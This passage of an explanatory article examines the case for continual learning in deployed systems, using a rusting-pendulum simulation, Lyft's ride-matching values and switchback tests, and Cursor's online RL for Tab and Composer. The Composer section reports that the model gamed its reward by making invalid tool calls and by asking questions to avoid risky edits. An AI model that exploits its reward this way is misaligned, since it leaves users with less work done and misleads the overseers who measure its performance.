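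A policy can be useful without being the best possible one. For example, Hwangbo and colleagues' policies kept working without further learning despite months of changes to the ANYmal robot, although more learning might have improved its gait.

### A pendulum that rusts

Behdin and colleagues illustrate their argument with a simulated pendulum. The agent applies torque at a hinge to swing a rod upright and keep it there. In the modified version, friction at the hinge increases over time, as if the joint were rusting.

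One agent kept learning throughout a single episode of 250,000 steps. The researchers saved a copy of its policy every 30,000 steps and ran each copy without further learning. When friction was constant, the later copies did as well as the agent that kept learning. When friction rose, those copies got worse because they had never learned to apply the larger torques that a rusty hinge requires. The pattern held across 30 runs.

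The experiment separates the number of samples from their content. Another 100,000 steps at low friction would not have taught a frozen policy how to move a rusty hinge. But the comparison favours continual learning, because each frozen policy had trained only on the friction levels that occurred before it was copied. The experiment did not include a policy trained on the full range of friction, which might have remained useful for much longer.

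Behdin and colleagues also present the sim-to-real gap as evidence that robots should learn after deployment. Learning from real experience can help, but it does not always solve the problem, as the failed direct-transfer runs in Wagenmaker and colleagues' puck experiment showed.

### Lyft's matching system

The two deployed systems Behdin and colleagues discuss in most detail are software services, not robots trained in simulation. One is the system Lyft, a North American ride-hailing company, uses to match drivers with passengers. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) is the company's own account of it.

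Every few seconds, Lyft chooses a set of matches between waiting requests and available drivers. Sending the nearest driver can be a poor choice, because each trip also determines where that driver will be available next. The learning system therefore estimates V(s), the amount a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the following hours.

Suppose a driver in Oakland at 7 a.m. can expect to earn $225. A trip to San Francisco pays $45, and a driver who arrives there can expect to earn another $200. Ignoring cancellations and the discount on later earnings, the trip is worth

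45 + 200 − 225 = $20

more than the driver's current prospects. Lyft uses this difference as the score for the match and chooses the set of matches with the highest total score. After the match, the system also moves its estimate for Oakland in the direction of the new result. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate would rise by $2, to $227.

Lyft's system updates its estimates continuously as requests and matches come in. Earlier ride-hailing systems typically learned values from historical data and then used them unchanged for an extended period, such as a week. Lyft began its project in early 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting both rider demand and driver supply. In Miami, the system's estimates rose above the previous week's level on New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, and returned to near that level a few days later.

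The engineers estimated these values with a fairly simple method that adds up contributions from factors such as location, time and vehicle type. They thought deep networks could do the task but were not transparent enough for such an important real-time system. Even with the simpler method, an early version recommended a nontrivial number of poor matches because it ignored some complications of the market.

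### Switchback tests

Companies usually test a change by giving it to a random half of their users. Lyft could not do this because all its passengers depend on the same drivers. If the new system moved drivers to better places for half the passengers, the other half would benefit too, so the comparison would understate the effect.

Lyft instead used switchback tests, which turn the new system on and off for everyone in a region. In a simplified version of the design, a random draw decides whether Monday's first hour uses the old or the new system, and the second hour uses the other. The following week reverses the schedule. Each hour of the week contributes one result from each system, so differences between a quiet Monday night and a busy Friday evening cancel out. Each region has its own random schedule.

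Drivers don't move to new positions immediately, so results just after a switch mix the effects of both systems. Azagirre and colleagues discarded data from around each switch. They found that most measures took two to three hours to settle, so each period needed to last more than four hours. A week contains 168 one-hour periods but only 42 four-hour periods, so a reliable test took much longer. The final tests ran for weeks and covered all of Lyft's regions.

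With the new system, the share of requests for which Lyft could not find a driver fell by 13%. Passenger cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of trips with five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft estimated that the change would add more than $30 million a year in revenue, and introduced the system in all its regions in 2021.

The tests are good evidence that the new system was better than the old one, but much weaker evidence for continual learning, because the old system did not use reinforcement learning to estimate future earnings. The 13% improvement includes the benefit of planning ahead as well as any benefit of updating the estimates in real time. To isolate the effect of real-time updates, Lyft would have to compare its system with a copy that plans ahead in the same way but keeps its estimates fixed for a week.

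### Learning from programmers at Cursor

The other case is Cursor Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor that predicts a programmer's next change. The user can accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user will accept with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

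0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The policy therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it.

The training method needs data from the current version of the policy, so Cursor repeatedly releases a new version, collects users' responses and trains the next one. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The service handles over 400 million requests a day, which is at least 25 to 33 million in that time on average. That is hundreds of times the number of real steps in the puck experiment, so a method that works with Cursor's volume of feedback may be impractical for a single robot.

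The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions per request as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions, which is what the reward encouraged. As with Lyft, the comparison was with an older model, so it doesn't separate the value of updating frequently from the value of training on real responses in the first place.

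Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. Composer trains mainly in simulated coding environments, then learns from real use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a test on users, Composer's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains from real use are modest, but the model had already trained extensively in simulation.

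Training on real users also led Composer to exploit its reward. Composer reads files and runs programs using commands named tool calls. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. At another point, it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

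Cursor corrected the first problem by counting broken calls as failures and the second by changing the reward. More data from real users would not have fixed either problem, because the reward was higher for the unwanted behaviour. Real samples remove the differences between a simulator and reality, but they don't correct a reward that measures the wrong thing.

### When a frozen policy is enough

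Some deployed systems don't need to keep learning. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a checkers program that provably solved the game, so further learning can't improve its results. They also accept periodic retraining as a legitimate way to adapt a policy, but they object that people usually decide when to retrain, and performance can fall in the meantime. For many systems, the practical question is therefore how often to update the policy and who should approve each update.

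Frequent updates reduce the losses from a changing world but create more chances to release a bad version. Suppose a frozen policy starts with a return of 100 and loses d points a week as conditions change. Over a year, its average return is about 26d below 100. A policy that updates every week loses only about d/2 to these changes. But if one update in 50 lowers the return by 50 points until the following week, bad updates cost it another point on average. The learning policy then has the higher average only if

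26d > d/2 + 1,

which means that d must be above about 0.04, or roughly 2 points a year.

Even slow change can therefore justify continued learning if only the average matters. But in this example, the learning policy also has about one very bad week a year. Users of a code editor might get poor suggestions that week, but a walking robot might fall repeatedly, so a frozen policy that slowly becomes less efficient may be safer for the robot.

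Tests before release can reduce this risk. If they catch nine out of ten bad updates, the average loss from bad updates in the example falls from 1 point to 0.1. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a new version of Composer may be worse in unexpected ways, so Cursor tests each version before releasing it. The whole cycle takes about five hours. A drop of 50 points is easy to detect in a few trials, but the same tests could miss a weakness that appears only on an unusual floor. Theoretical guarantees of improvement can't replace such tests because their conditions are too demanding.

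Behdin and colleagues respond to the safety objection by pointing out that a frozen policy can become unsafe too. They recommend constant monitoring and a backup policy that can take over if the learning policy misbehaves. This is reasonable advice for systems that can measure their own performance accurately, but many robots can't, including the G1 humanoid in Khor and Weng's tests. A robot that learns from a faulty sensor may get steadily worse while its recorded reward improves.
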